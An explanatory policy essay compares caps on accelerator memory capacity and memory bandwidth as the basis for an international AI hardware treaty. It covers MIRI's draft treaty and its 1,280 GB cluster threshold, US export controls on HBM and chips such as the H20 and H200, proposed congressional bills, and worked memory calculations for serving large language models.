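# Memory capacity or memory bandwidth: which should an AI hardware treaty cap?

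## What a hardware treaty counts, and the two memory quantities

An AI hardware treaty would be an agreement between states to limit, or at least monitor, the chips that advanced AI needs. No such treaty exists, but researchers have written several drafts. One of the more detailed, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit any training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and would approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

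Inspectors need a physical quantity to measure, because they cannot tell how dangerous an AI model is by looking at a building full of chips. Most proposals count arithmetic, either as the total number of operations done (FLOP) or as the rate at which a chip can do them (FLOP/s). Chips also have memory, which can be measured by capacity or bandwidth. Memory capacity, in gigabytes (GB), is how much data the memory holds. Memory bandwidth, in terabytes per second (TB/s), is how much data can move between the memory and the processor each second.

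### Why limit hardware at all

Developers make an AI model out of algorithms, data and computing power. Anyone can copy algorithms and data in secret at almost no cost, but chips must be manufactured, shipped, housed and cooled. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* argues for starting with computing power, or "compute", because frontier AI cannot do without it and the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters are also hard to hide, and governments can withhold chips in a way they cannot withhold ideas. Finally, compute is measurable, and the brief lists memory alongside operations per second as one measure.

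The supply chain also makes new chips easier to track, because there are few factories to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and asked where enforcement would fail. They note that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, that only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and that only three companies make the specialised memory.

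Hardware is still an imperfect thing to limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to train a model of given ability fall by a factor of three each year as algorithms improve. If that continues, a training run that takes 9,000 chips now will take 3,000 next year and 1,000 the year after. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the number of chips shrinks, the first part of enforcement to fail is finding hidden facilities. Satellites reliably spot sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Setting the limit in bytes instead of operations would not solve this problem.

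### Where a cap can apply

A cap can apply to a single chip, a cluster or a national total, and the choice affects how hardware owners can get around it.

A per-chip cap bans making or selling any chip above a certain specification. US export controls on AI chips largely work this way. Compliance is easy to check because units of the same model are much alike, but a buyer can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them.

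A cluster is a set of chips linked fast enough to work on one job. The MIRI draft requires owners to register each "covered chip cluster" and open it to monitoring. Its definition of the term now includes memory as well as arithmetic. A cap on clusters applies even to a buyer who accumulates many weak chips, but it also gives owners a reason to split their hardware into groups that are each just under the cap, so somebody has to decide where one cluster ends and another begins.

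A national total covers every relevant chip in a country. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include caps on chip production, which would hold such totals down. The total bears on how much AI a country can run, but not on how its chips are arranged. A hundred thousand chips in one building are far better suited to training a frontier model than the same number spread over a thousand sites, though both add the same amount to the total. Counting a national total also requires the most information. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, counted about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company, but the facilities it had identified housed only 15% of the chips.

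### One accelerator and its three numbers

These chips are accelerators, which are processors specialised for the arithmetic of AI models. Each shares a package with its own memory. The H100, which the US company NVIDIA announced in 2022, is now the common unit for comparing them, and the MIRI draft converts other chips into "H100-equivalents".

NVIDIA lists the version of the H100 used in multi-chip servers as having 80 GB of memory, a memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s and an arithmetic speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. NVIDIA (2022) explains that the chip's highest speed ratings, such as this one, assume "sparsity", a technique that doubles the speed when half the numbers in a model are zeros in a regular pattern. On ordinary, dense numbers the H100 reaches about 990 trillion FLOP/s, and the H100-equivalent is based on this lower figure.

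Dividing bandwidth by capacity gives the number of times per second a chip can read its entire memory. An H100, with 80 GB of memory and 3.35 TB/s of bandwidth, can do this about 42 times a second. If its capacity doubled and its bandwidth stayed the same, it could hold a model twice as large but read all of it only about 21 times a second.

### How a memory stack supplies both quantities

The H100, like most leading accelerators, uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Ordinary computer memory sits on separate chips some distance from the processor and connects to it through fairly narrow channels. HBM makers stack thin layers of memory, run tiny vertical wires through the stack, and place it right beside the processor, where there is room for many more connections. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) uses a factory analogy in which HBM is "both the stockroom and the conveyor belt".

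A stack's capacity is the number of layers times the data each layer holds. Under HBM3, a standard published by the trade body JEDEC, a stack can have 4 to 16 layers, and each layer holds 8 to 32 gigabits. Eight layers of 16 gigabits make 128 gigabits, which is 16 GB, since a byte is eight bits. The H100 has five stacks of that size, for a total of 80 GB.

A stack's bandwidth is the number of data lines between it and the processor times the speed of each line, regardless of how many layers the stack has. An HBM3 stack has 1,024 lines, and the standard allows each to carry up to 6.4 gigabits a second, which gives 819 GB/s per stack. Five stacks at full speed would deliver about 4.1 TB/s. The H100 is rated at 3.35 TB/s over 5,120 lines, or about 5.2 gigabits a second per line, so NVIDIA runs the memory somewhat below the standard's maximum speed.

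| Stack | Layers × density | Capacity | Lines × speed | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3, 8 layers | 8 × 16 Gb | 16 GB | 1,024 × 6.4 Gb/s | 819 GB/s |
| HBM3, 12 layers | 12 × 16 Gb | 24 GB | 1,024 × 6.4 Gb/s | 819 GB/s |
| HBM3, largest in the standard | 16 × 32 Gb | 64 GB | 1,024 × 6.4 Gb/s | 819 GB/s |
| HBM4, largest in the standard | 16 × 32 Gb | 64 GB | 2,048 × 8 Gb/s | 2,048 GB/s |

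Manufacturers can therefore change one quantity without changing the other. AnandTech's *SK Hynix Announces Its First HBM3 Memory* described 16 GB and 24 GB products with the same bandwidth. For the newer HBM4 standard, JEDEC doubled the number of lines and raised their speed, which multiplies bandwidth by two and a half, but kept the largest permitted stack at 64 GB. But a chip designer who adds another stack of the same kind gets more of both, so capacity and bandwidth often rise together from one accelerator to the next and are easy to treat as one thing.

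HBM also has some features that make it attractive to control directly. *High Bandwidth Memory*, a primer by Freed, Pilz and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, notes that only three companies produce it at a globally competitive scale. According to AI Frontiers, those companies make 97% of HBM, which accounts for about half of an AI chip's production cost. The manufacturers finish the memory stacks before another plant joins the stacks to the processor, so inspectors could in principle count the memory before it goes into an accelerator. A simple count of accelerators is also a poorer guide to memory than it used to be. In *Scaling the Memory Wall*, SemiAnalysis expects NVIDIA's planned Rubin Ultra to carry about 1 TB per chip, more than twelve times as much as an H100.

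### What a language model does with its memory

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that combines them with the text it receives. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives its size as 140 GB when each weight takes up 16 bits. That is too large for one H100, but two can hold it with 20 GB to spare.

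Suppose a user pastes a tenancy agreement into a prompt and asks how much notice the landlord must give. The text is about 4,000 tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a model processes. In the prefill phase, the model processes all 4,000 at once. The chips fetch each block of weights from memory and apply it to thousands of tokens before fetching the next, so they do a lot of arithmetic for every byte they read, and FLOP/s limits the speed of this phase.

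The model stores intermediate results for every token in the KV cache so that it does not have to recompute them. In Llama 3 70B, the cache takes up about 1.3 GB for 4,000 tokens.

In the next stage, decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time, first "Two", then "months", and so on. For each new token, the chips must read all 140 GB of weights again, plus the cache. With a single user, they apply each weight to only one token per read, so the arithmetic units are idle most of the time. Memory bandwidth therefore limits decoding speed, and a chip with twice the FLOP/s but the same TB/s would be hardly any faster.

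Capacity limits how many conversations the chips can hold at once and how long each can be. A company serving many users at once can read the weights once for all of them, but each conversation needs its own cache, and the 20 GB left on the two H100s would hold the caches of at most fifteen conversations like this one. If the user instead pastes in a case file of 128,000 tokens, the cache alone takes 42.9 GB, which is more than the two H100s have left.

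Training a model takes more computation than answering a question with it. The developer repeatedly runs text through the model, trillions of tokens in all, compares its predictions with the real text and adjusts the weights. Because the chips process many tokens together, training resembles prefill more than decoding, and arithmetic speed is usually the main limit. Training still needs a lot of memory, because the chips must store the weights, the pending adjustments and other working data.

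All of these sizes depend on numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each weight, so the same memory can hold a larger model at lower precision. NVIDIA states that going from 16 bits to 8 halves the storage and doubles the arithmetic rate on the H100. Llama 3 70B needs about 70 GB at 8 bits, which fits on a single chip, and about 35 GB at 4 bits. Lower precision may reduce accuracy, but Patel and Singh describe methods that bring weights down to three or four bits with very little loss.

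### Gigabytes or terabytes per second?

Existing drafts mostly set thresholds for arithmetic, but there is a reasonable case that arithmetic is the wrong thing to track, at least for AI systems in use. Patel and Singh argue that memory has become the decisive constraint on hardware for language models. Their strongest evidence comes from decoding, and they say that prefill is limited by arithmetic, so the claim is less secure for training. If a treaty is meant to restrain how many AI systems run and how fast, a limit on FLOP/s alone could miss the main constraint. Negotiators who decide to cap memory would then have to choose between a cap on capacity, in gigabytes, and a cap on bandwidth, in terabytes per second.

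The quantity a treaty caps should track the capability of concern, so that more of it makes that capability easier to achieve and less makes it harder. Which quantity does this depends on what the treaty is for. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B both have 140 GB of weights at 16 bits and need the same cache for a conversation of a given length. But Patel and Singh estimate that Llama 3 70B took about 7.5 times as many operations to train (6.3 × 10^24 against 8.4 × 10^23), which puts the two models on opposite sides of the MIRI draft's line for prohibited training. The memory a finished model occupies is therefore a poor guide to how much training went into it, though it may be a good guide to what it takes to run it.

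The quantity must also be meaningful when summed across machines, or it will be of little use for clusters and national totals. Eight H100s have a total of 640 GB of memory and 26.8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, but a total is only worth writing into a treaty if the machines can use it together. Each processor reads its own 80 GB at 3.35 TB/s and reaches its neighbours' memory through slower links.

Finally, rivals must be able to get the same number from the same hardware, because governments that distrust each other will dispute any ambiguous figure. Arithmetic speed is highly ambiguous. NVIDIA's specifications for the H100 give 1,979 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits, both with sparsity, while the H100-equivalent uses 990 trillion. Memory figures seem less ambiguous, but they also vary. The same NVIDIA page gives the H100's bandwidth as 3.35 TB/s in its specifications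 table and 3 TB/s in the text above it, and it lists a second H100 model with 94 GB and 3.9 TB/s.

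## Memory limits in existing export rules and treaty drafts

Memory capacity and memory bandwidth both already appear in texts that limit AI hardware. MIRI's draft agreement includes a capacity threshold to help determine which clusters owners must register. US export controls are based partly on bandwidth, which affects which chips and memory stacks companies may sell to China.

### The 1,280 GB threshold in the MIRI draft

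MIRI's draft originally set the criterion for monitoring clusters by arithmetic speed alone. It defined a covered chip cluster as any set or network of AI chips with a combined computing capacity above 16 H100-equivalents.

The draft compares chips that work at different precisions using total processing performance (TPP), a score borrowed from US export controls. TPP is the number of dense operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers it multiplies, with each multiply-accumulate counted as two operations. The H100 can do 990 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or 15,840. A chip that doubles its speed by halving its precision keeps the same TPP. Sixteen H100s have a combined TPP of 253,440.

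Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between separate machines total more than 25 gigabits a second, or if their owner has networked them to work together. The 25-gigabit threshold is for interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between machines. It equals about 3 gigabytes a second, roughly a thousandth of the rate at which a single H100 exchanges data with its own memory. *Article II*, part of a treaty text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same definition and adds examples, such as three servers of eight H100s each in the same building. Two such servers hold exactly 16 H100s and fall just outside the definition.

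MIRI changed the definition in April 2026. The new wording, in its post *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), adds "or accelerator memory" after "computing capacity" and ends with a sentence that sets the memory of 16 H100s at 1,280 GB. A cluster is now covered if it exceeds either the computing or the memory threshold. MIRI made the change because, in its simulation, the memory test nearly doubled the cost of secretly training a frontier model on scattered, unregistered hardware and required five times as many sites. These estimates are provisional because the simulator extrapolates from published experiments to untested scales, and the post summarises a research report that MIRI had not yet published.

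The new test matters for hardware with a lot of memory relative to its speed. Suppose a company owns 20 accelerators, each with half the arithmetic speed of an H100 but the same 80 GB of memory. Together they make 10 H100-equivalents, well under the original threshold, but the company would now have to register them because they have 1,600 GB of memory. In general, a growing cluster reaches the memory threshold before the arithmetic one whenever it has more than 80 GB per H100-equivalent.

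The amendment's wording is imprecise. *Article II* defines an H100-equivalent as a unit of arithmetic speed, so "accelerator memory greater than 16 H100-equivalents" makes sense only because a figure in gigabytes follows it. MIRI's explanation refers to "high-bandwidth memory", while the definition refers to "accelerator memory", which would include the other kinds of memory that some accelerators use. A final treaty would have to specify which kinds count.

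Two versions of the draft are in circulation. MIRI's April wording is newer, but in June 2026 the book's website still had the definition based on arithmetic alone, so anyone who cites the draft's threshold needs to say which version they mean.

### Bandwidth per square millimetre

The US Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It scores a chip by its total processing performance (TPP) and its performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. A company needs a licence to sell China a chip above the Bureau's thresholds, and the Bureau often reviews applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it expects to refuse them.

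*Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that these controls at first had no country-wide restriction on memory chips. Under the 2022 and 2023 rules, Chinese firms could therefore buy HBM in large volumes and package it with their own processors, such as Huawei's Ascend series.

The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap in December 2024. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) requires a licence to send China any memory stack with a "memory bandwidth density" (bandwidth divided by the stack's area) above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. The Bureau noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded this limit. The rule covers any memory above this density, whether or not it follows JEDEC's HBM standards, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the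 control by renaming its product.

The Bureau divided bandwidth by area because chip designers could otherwise get around the limit by using more, smaller stacks. A ban on stacks above 500 GB/s would have covered a full-speed HBM3 stack, which delivers 819 GB/s. But a manufacturer could have made stacks with half the area and half the data lines, each delivering about 410 GB/s, and a designer could have used twice as many. The actual rule would still cover these smaller stacks, because halving both area and bandwidth leaves the density unchanged.

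Capacity does not affect the score, because adding layers to a stack increases its capacity without changing its bandwidth or area. The Bureau mentioned capacity in its reasons for the rule, arguing that faster processors need more capacity and more bandwidth, but it included only bandwidth in the test.

Some older memory can still reach China under an exception for stacks with a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre. In the Bureau's text, the country-wide control begins at 2, and 3.3 is the upper limit of the exception, although CSIS and The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* both give 3.3 as the point where the control begins. The Next Platform estimates that HBM2, which dates from 2016, has a density of about 3.1 and that its successor HBM2E reaches between 3.7 and 4.6. The estimates are rough because the site had to guess the area of a stack, but they suggest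 that HBM2 is about the best memory that qualifies.

The exception also contains a procedure for counting memory stacks, which may interest treaty designers more than the threshold does. The procedure applies when an exporter ships stacks to a packaging plant whose owner is not from the United States or certain allied countries. The plant must send the finished chips back, and the exporter must check that they contain as many stacks as it shipped. If the two counts differ by more than 1%, the exporter must resolve the discrepancy before it ships anything more to that plant or to the chips' designer. If it cannot, it must report the discrepancy to the Bureau within 60 days of noticing it.

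These rules apply only to memory sold on its own. Once a plant has joined the memory stacks to a processor, the Bureau treats the result as an accelerator and applies its accelerator rules, which in 2024 still rated chips by their arithmetic performance.

### The licence requirement for the H20

This left room for an accelerator with modest arithmetic speed and fast memory. NVIDIA was selling one, the H20, in China. Fortune (2025) describes it as the company's latest attempt at a processor that complied with US law.

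On 9 April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. According to NVIDIA's filing to investors, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government said it was concerned that buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer. NVIDIA took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments (NVIDIA, 2025). The Commerce Department also restricted AMD's MI308 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs as US gov't chokes off*).

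NVIDIA's description of the requirement has no numbers in it. The likely ones come from press reports about Intel, which TrendForce (2025) summarised. Intel reportedly told clients that a chip needed a licence if it reached any of three levels:

- 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth
- 1,100 GB/s of input and output bandwidth, which is the traffic with other chips and the rest of the machine
- 1,700 GB/s for the two combined

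A chip with 1,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth and 800 GB/s of input/output bandwidth would be below both individual limits, but its total of 1,800 GB/s would still trigger the requirement. The public learned of the three limits third-hand, but legislators later put the same numbers into bills, which makes them more credible.

### The two ceilings in the January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. HBM is a type of DRAM. The Bureau names NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as qualifying. An H100 would also qualify, with about three-quarters of the permitted TPP and half of the permitted bandwidth.

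Total DRAM bandwidth is the most carefully defined memory quantity in these texts. It covers all traffic between the chip and its DRAM, in gigabytes per second, whether the memory is in the same package, such as HBM, or mounted separately, such as the GDDR chips on graphics cards. A designer therefore cannot lower the figure by moving memory out of the package.

Some chips can also read memory that belongs to another part of the machine, through the same links they use to communicate with other chips. The Bureau leaves this traffic out of total DRAM bandwidth if the exporter has already counted it as interconnect bandwidth. The exporter must include any DRAM traffic it has not counted that way, wherever the memory is.

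The January rule may still have a weakness because it sets no ceiling on interconnect bandwidth. A chip with 6,000 GB/s to its own memory and 1,000 GB/s to remote memory over its interconnect would stay under the 6,500 GB/s limit, even though it could access memory at 7,000 GB/s in total. The combined limit that Intel reportedly described would prevent this.

The Bureau's rule does not limit capacity, but it requires an exporter to report the chip's "copackaged DRAM capacity" in its application, together with its TPP, both kinds of bandwidth and its peak power consumption. The exporter must also explain any changes to the specifications since launch. An independent laboratory in the United States then confirms that none of the chip's capabilities exceeds what the application states, and it can do this by testing a sample that it picks from each batch. The rule's notes define both kinds of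 bandwidth but not capacity. A chip that meets both criteria would still meet them if its manufacturer used taller memory stacks and changed nothing else. Officials would see the larger capacity in the application and could refuse a licence because of it, but the rule does not specify the capacity at which they should.

The rule also limits export volume, which the Bureau measures only in TPP. The total TPP of a product that a company exports to China may not exceed 50% of the total TPP of the same product that it has shipped to customers in the United States. For a single model such as the H200, counting chips or gigabytes would set the same limit, because every H200 has the same TPP and the same memory. The choice of unit would matter in a treaty that added up many different models.

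The Bureau does not explain how it chose 21,000 and 6,500, except by naming the chips it wants to fall below them. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), interprets both numbers as proxies for the ability to train advanced AI. According to the analysis, higher bandwidth lets developers train larger models, use their chips more efficiently and adopt memory-intensive designs. Bandwidth's role in decoding would not support a claim this broad, and the rule contains no evidence for it.

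### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have since proposed to put bandwidth limits into law. In December 2025, Representative Mast and six colleagues introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act (U.S. Congress, *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions on Weaponizable Advanced Technology*, 2025), which would require a licence for certain chips. The U.S. Senate draft covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and chips with a lower TPP if their performance density is high enough. It also covers any chip that reaches 1,400 GB/s of DRAM bandwidth, 1,100 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth or 1,700 GB/s for the two combined. Intel reportedly gave its clients the same bandwidth figures.

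These thresholds are much lower than those of January 2026, but they determine which chips need a licence, while the January ceilings of 21,000 for TPP and 6,500 for DRAM bandwidth determine which applications get a more favourable review. An H100 exceeds the bill's limits for both TPP and DRAM bandwidth, so its exporter would need a licence, but it is below both January ceilings. The two sets of thresholds can therefore coexist, and Senator Jim Banks (2026) presents the bill as a way to turn the January controls into law.

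Both chambers' versions allow for the numbers going out of date. They would let the Commerce Department change the technical parameters after 18 months in the House version and 24 months in the Senate draft. In the House version, as published by the U.S. Congress, a committee of officials would first have to approve the change by majority vote.

Capacity appears in this legislation only as something to report. An amendment dated 17 June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require an assessment of Chinese AI chips that includes their "memory capacity and bandwidth".

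### Why exceeding either limit is enough

MIRI's definition and the January rule have the same structure, although the definition joins its two limits with "or" and the rule joins them with "and". Under the January rule, a chip must be below both ceilings to qualify for case-by-case review, so reaching either one disqualifies it. A chip with a TPP of 15,000 and 7,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth would face a presumption of denial, and so would a chip with a TPP of 25,000 and 3,000 GB/s. Similarly, a cluster must be registered under the MIRI draft if it has too much arithmetic speed or too much memory.

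The alternative would be to restrict only hardware that exceeds both limits. A designer could then avoid the restriction by keeping one number below its limit, however high the other went. Restricting hardware that exceeds either limit prevents this, but it also covers hardware that is strong in only one respect. The company with 20 half-speed accelerators would have to register even if it only used them to run a customer-service chatbot.

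An "either" rule also lets an owner reach both limits at once. Under the MIRI draft, sixteen H100s have all of the permitted arithmetic speed and all of the permitted memory. The bills address this problem for the two kinds of bandwidth by limiting their total to 1,700 GB/s. Without that combined limit, a chip could have just under 1,400 GB/s to its memory and just under 1,100 GB/s to other chips, for a total of nearly 2,500 GB/s. Neither the MIRI draft nor the January rule has a combined limit for arithmetic and memory.

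The same hardware can get quite different results under these texts, as the H100 shows:

| Text | Quantity and limit | Applies to | Consequence above the limit | The H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, April 2026 | 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB | Cluster | Registration and monitoring | 16 chips are exempt, 17 are covered |
| HBM controls, December 2024 | 2 GB/s per mm² | Memory stack sold separately | Licence needed, usually refused to Chinese buyers | Its stacks would be well above the limit |
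| H20 requirement, April 2025, as Intel reportedly described it | 1,400 GB/s memory, 1,100 GB/s input and output, or 1,700 GB/s combined | Chip | Licence needed | Above the memory limit |
| US rule, January 2026 | TPP of 21,000 or 6,500 GB/s | Chip | Presumption of denial | Below both limits |

A treaty could add a memory test to an arithmetic test without losing coverage, as long as it covers hardware that meets either test. None of these texts limits both memory capacity and memory bandwidth. MIRI chose capacity and the US government chose bandwidth, and neither has published a comparison of the two.

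### What export rules can tell treaty designers

The US rules show that a government can define memory bandwidth precisely enough for companies to certify it and laboratories to test it. When the rules for accelerators measured arithmetic performance, NVIDIA sold China a chip that complied with them, and the US government then had to add memory bandwidth to the rules. The parties to a treaty that capped a single quantity should expect chip designers to work around the cap in the same way.

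But an export rule can work without the agreement of the country it is aimed at. The United States chose the units and the limits, and it requires a laboratory headquartered in the United States to test the chips there before they leave. China does not have to trust the result. Under a treaty it would have to, and the United States would have to trust the results for Chinese hardware. Inspectors would also have to measure accelerators already running in the other side's data centres, including models that the other side's companies designed and would rather keep private. Scher and colleagues expect so little trust between the parties that their draft supports separate verification efforts by the United States and China. The export rules have not been tested under comparable conditions. IAPS argues that the Bureau has almost no leverage over the chips once they are in China.

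Export rules also serve a different purpose from a treaty. The Bureau wants to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, so it can move the limits whenever the market or the politics change. It restricted the H20 in April 2025, and by late July, according to Fortune, the administration was signalling that it might allow sales as part of a trade truce. A treaty limit would bind the country that proposed it and would be much harder to revise.

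Export rules are also weak evidence of whether a memory cap would hold back a country's AI development, because they don't cover chips the country already has or makes itself. IAPS estimates that the January rule would let China buy up to 900,000 H200-equivalents, about two years of China's own production, even before further US sales raised the limit. Each of those chips could have memory bandwidth well below 6,500 GB/s.

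## What a cap on gigabytes limits

MIRI's 1,280 GB threshold is just the combined memory of sixteen H100s, so an owner or inspector can't tell from the number what kind of AI work fits below it. That depends on which model the owner has, how many people use it at once, and whether the owner is running a finished model or training a new one.

A set of chips can run a model only if the weights and the KV caches of all conversations in progress fit in memory together:

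capacity ≥ (parameters × bytes per parameter) + (users × context length × cache bytes per token)

Each parameter is one weight. Context length is the number of tokens in a conversation, including the prompt. The first term doesn't depend on the number of users, while the second grows with every user and every token. The software also needs some working space, so the total is a minimum.

### Where the cache term comes from

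A language model passes each token through a series of layers. In a standard layer, the model compares the current token with all the earlier ones, and for this it needs two lists of numbers per earlier token. It uses the "key" to judge how relevant that token is, and the "value" holds the information it takes from the token. A layer makes many such comparisons in parallel, in units called heads, and each key-value head has its own keys and values. The head size is the length of each list. This gives

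cache bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value.

Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model from 2024, is a good example because its design is fully public. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) lists 126 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128. The model therefore stores 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 = 258,048 numbers for each token, or about 258 kB at 8 bits (one byte) per number.

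Llama 3.1 405B has 128 heads that make comparisons, but Meta made the cache smaller by having every sixteen of them share one key-value head. Without this sharing, the cache would be much larger, at 4.1 MB per token. Patel and Singh trace a series of model design changes that each shrink the cache, and argue that hardware limits drove them. Designers have therefore been working around scarce memory for years without any treaty.

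### Llama 3.1 405B under the threshold

Suppose a company runs Llama 3.1 405B at 8 bits for 32 users, each with a conversation of 65,536 tokens, about the length of a short novel. The weights take 405 GB. Each user's cache takes 65,536 × 258,048 bytes, or 16.9 GB, so 32 users need about 541 GB. The total is 946 GB, which is below 1,280 GB. (Davies and colleagues give 881 GB for the same case, which matches if their gigabyte is 2^30 bytes instead of a billion.)

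The company has 334 GB to spare, enough to serve 51 users at a time instead of 32. If each conversation doubled in length to 131,072 tokens, the original 32 users would need 1,487 GB, and the company would have to register its cluster or serve no more than 25 users at a time. If it stored both weights and cache at 16 bits, it could serve only 13 users at the original conversation length.

A capacity cap doesn't limit how many people the company serves in a day, since a new user can take over the memory as soon as an earlier one leaves. How quickly the memory frees up depends partly on memory bandwidth.

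The cap can still make the service more expensive, because it limits how many users can share each read of the weights. Davies and colleagues estimate this benefit with an idealised model of Llama 3 70B running on a large system with conversations of about 4,000 tokens. Adding users until each user's speed falls by roughly 10% raises the system's output per watt almost thirtyfold. A company without the memory for those extra users would miss much of that gain.

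### A larger model that needs less memory

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows how much the calculation has changed. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it has 1.6 trillion parameters, about four times as many as Llama 3.1 405B, and supports conversations of a million tokens.

It is a "mixture-of-experts" model. Each layer contains 384 blocks of weights, called experts, and the model sends each token to only six of them, plus one that every token uses. Processing a token therefore uses only 49 billion parameters. Patel and Singh point out that all the experts must still stay in memory, because the next token may need different ones. The total number of parameters thus determines how much memory the model needs.

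DeepSeek-V4-Pro stores its 384 selectable experts at 4 bits per weight. The published dimensions imply that these experts contain about 1.55 trillion parameters, which take up 774 GB. If the other 50 billion or so take one byte each, the weights come to about 830 GB. The real figure is probably somewhat higher, because 4-bit formats also store scaling factors. eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* lists the 4-bit version of Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters, at 626 GB, or 0.57 bytes per parameter. At that rate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take about 910 GB.

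The cache is far smaller than Llama's. In about half of its 61 layers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro merges the cache entries of every four tokens into one, and in the rest it merges every 128. Each merged entry has 512 numbers that serve as both key and value, so the 2 in the formula disappears. DeepSeek stores 448 of those numbers at 8 bits and 64 at 16 bits, for a total of 576 bytes. With 30 layers of the first kind and 31 of the second, the cache per token is

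30 × 576 ÷ 4 + 31 × 576 ÷ 128 ≈ 4,460 bytes

An index that helps the model find relevant entries adds roughly 500 bytes per token if its numbers take 4 bits each. This brings the total to about 5 kB per token, one-fiftieth of Llama's, which is consistent with DeepSeek's estimate that its cache is about 2% the size of a common earlier design's.

The cache for 32 users with 65,536 tokens each takes about 10 GB. Even if each user had a million tokens, the cache would take about 160 GB, and total memory use would be at most 1,070 GB. A company could instead use the 1,280 GB to hold more than 1,100 of the 65,536-token conversations at once, although the chips might be too slow to serve so many people well. With Llama 3.1 405B, the same memory holds 51 conversations of that length.

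Some models do exceed the threshold. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its model card. Moonshot says on its website, Kimi, that no earlier open model was as large. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights alone would take at least 1,400 GB, which would require eighteen H100s. The cache is small for a model of this size because only 24 of the 93 layers have a cache that grows with the conversation. It takes 22.9 binary gigabytes per million tokens, or about 25 kB per token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

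The table compares these models and DeepSeek-V3, an older model that Davies and colleagues also analysed, for the same 32 users.

| Model | Parameters | Weights | Cache per token | Cache for 32 users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B at 8 bits | 405 billion | 405 GB | 258 kB | 541 GB | 946 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 at 8 bits | 671 billion | 671 GB | 35 kB | 74 GB | 745 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mostly at 4 bits | 1.6 trillion | 830–910 GB | 5 kB | 10 GB | 840–920 GB |
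| Kimi K3, if stored at 4 bits | 2.8 trillion | at least 1,400 GB | 25 kB | 52 GB | at least 1,450 GB |

Llama 3.1 405B has the fewest parameters of the four, but it needs more memory than either DeepSeek model. An inspector who knows only how much memory a cluster has cannot work out the largest model it runs or the number of users it serves. The inspector would also need to know the model's design and precision, and the owner can change both without changing the hardware.

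### Why training needs more memory

Training puts more into memory than running does. SemiAnalysis lists four things that an accelerator has to hold:

- the weights
- the activations, which are the intermediate results of processing a batch of text
- the gradients, which indicate how to change each weight to improve the model's predictions
- the optimiser state, which consists of running statistics that the training program uses to decide how large each change should be

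The number of bytes per parameter depends on the training method. A common method stores each weight and each gradient at 16 bits, which takes 4 bytes in total. It also keeps a 32-bit copy of each weight, which takes another 4 bytes, so that rounding does not erase very small changes. The widely used Adam optimiser keeps two running averages for each weight, which take 8 bytes at 32 bits each. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, not counting activations.

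At 16 bytes per parameter, 1,280 GB is enough for 80 billion parameters, with no room left for activations. A model the size of Llama 3 70B would take 1,120 GB, leaving 160 GB for activations. Their memory use is the easiest to reduce, because a developer can process less text at a time, or discard intermediate results and recompute them when needed. DeepSeek recomputes most of the results that pass between layers.

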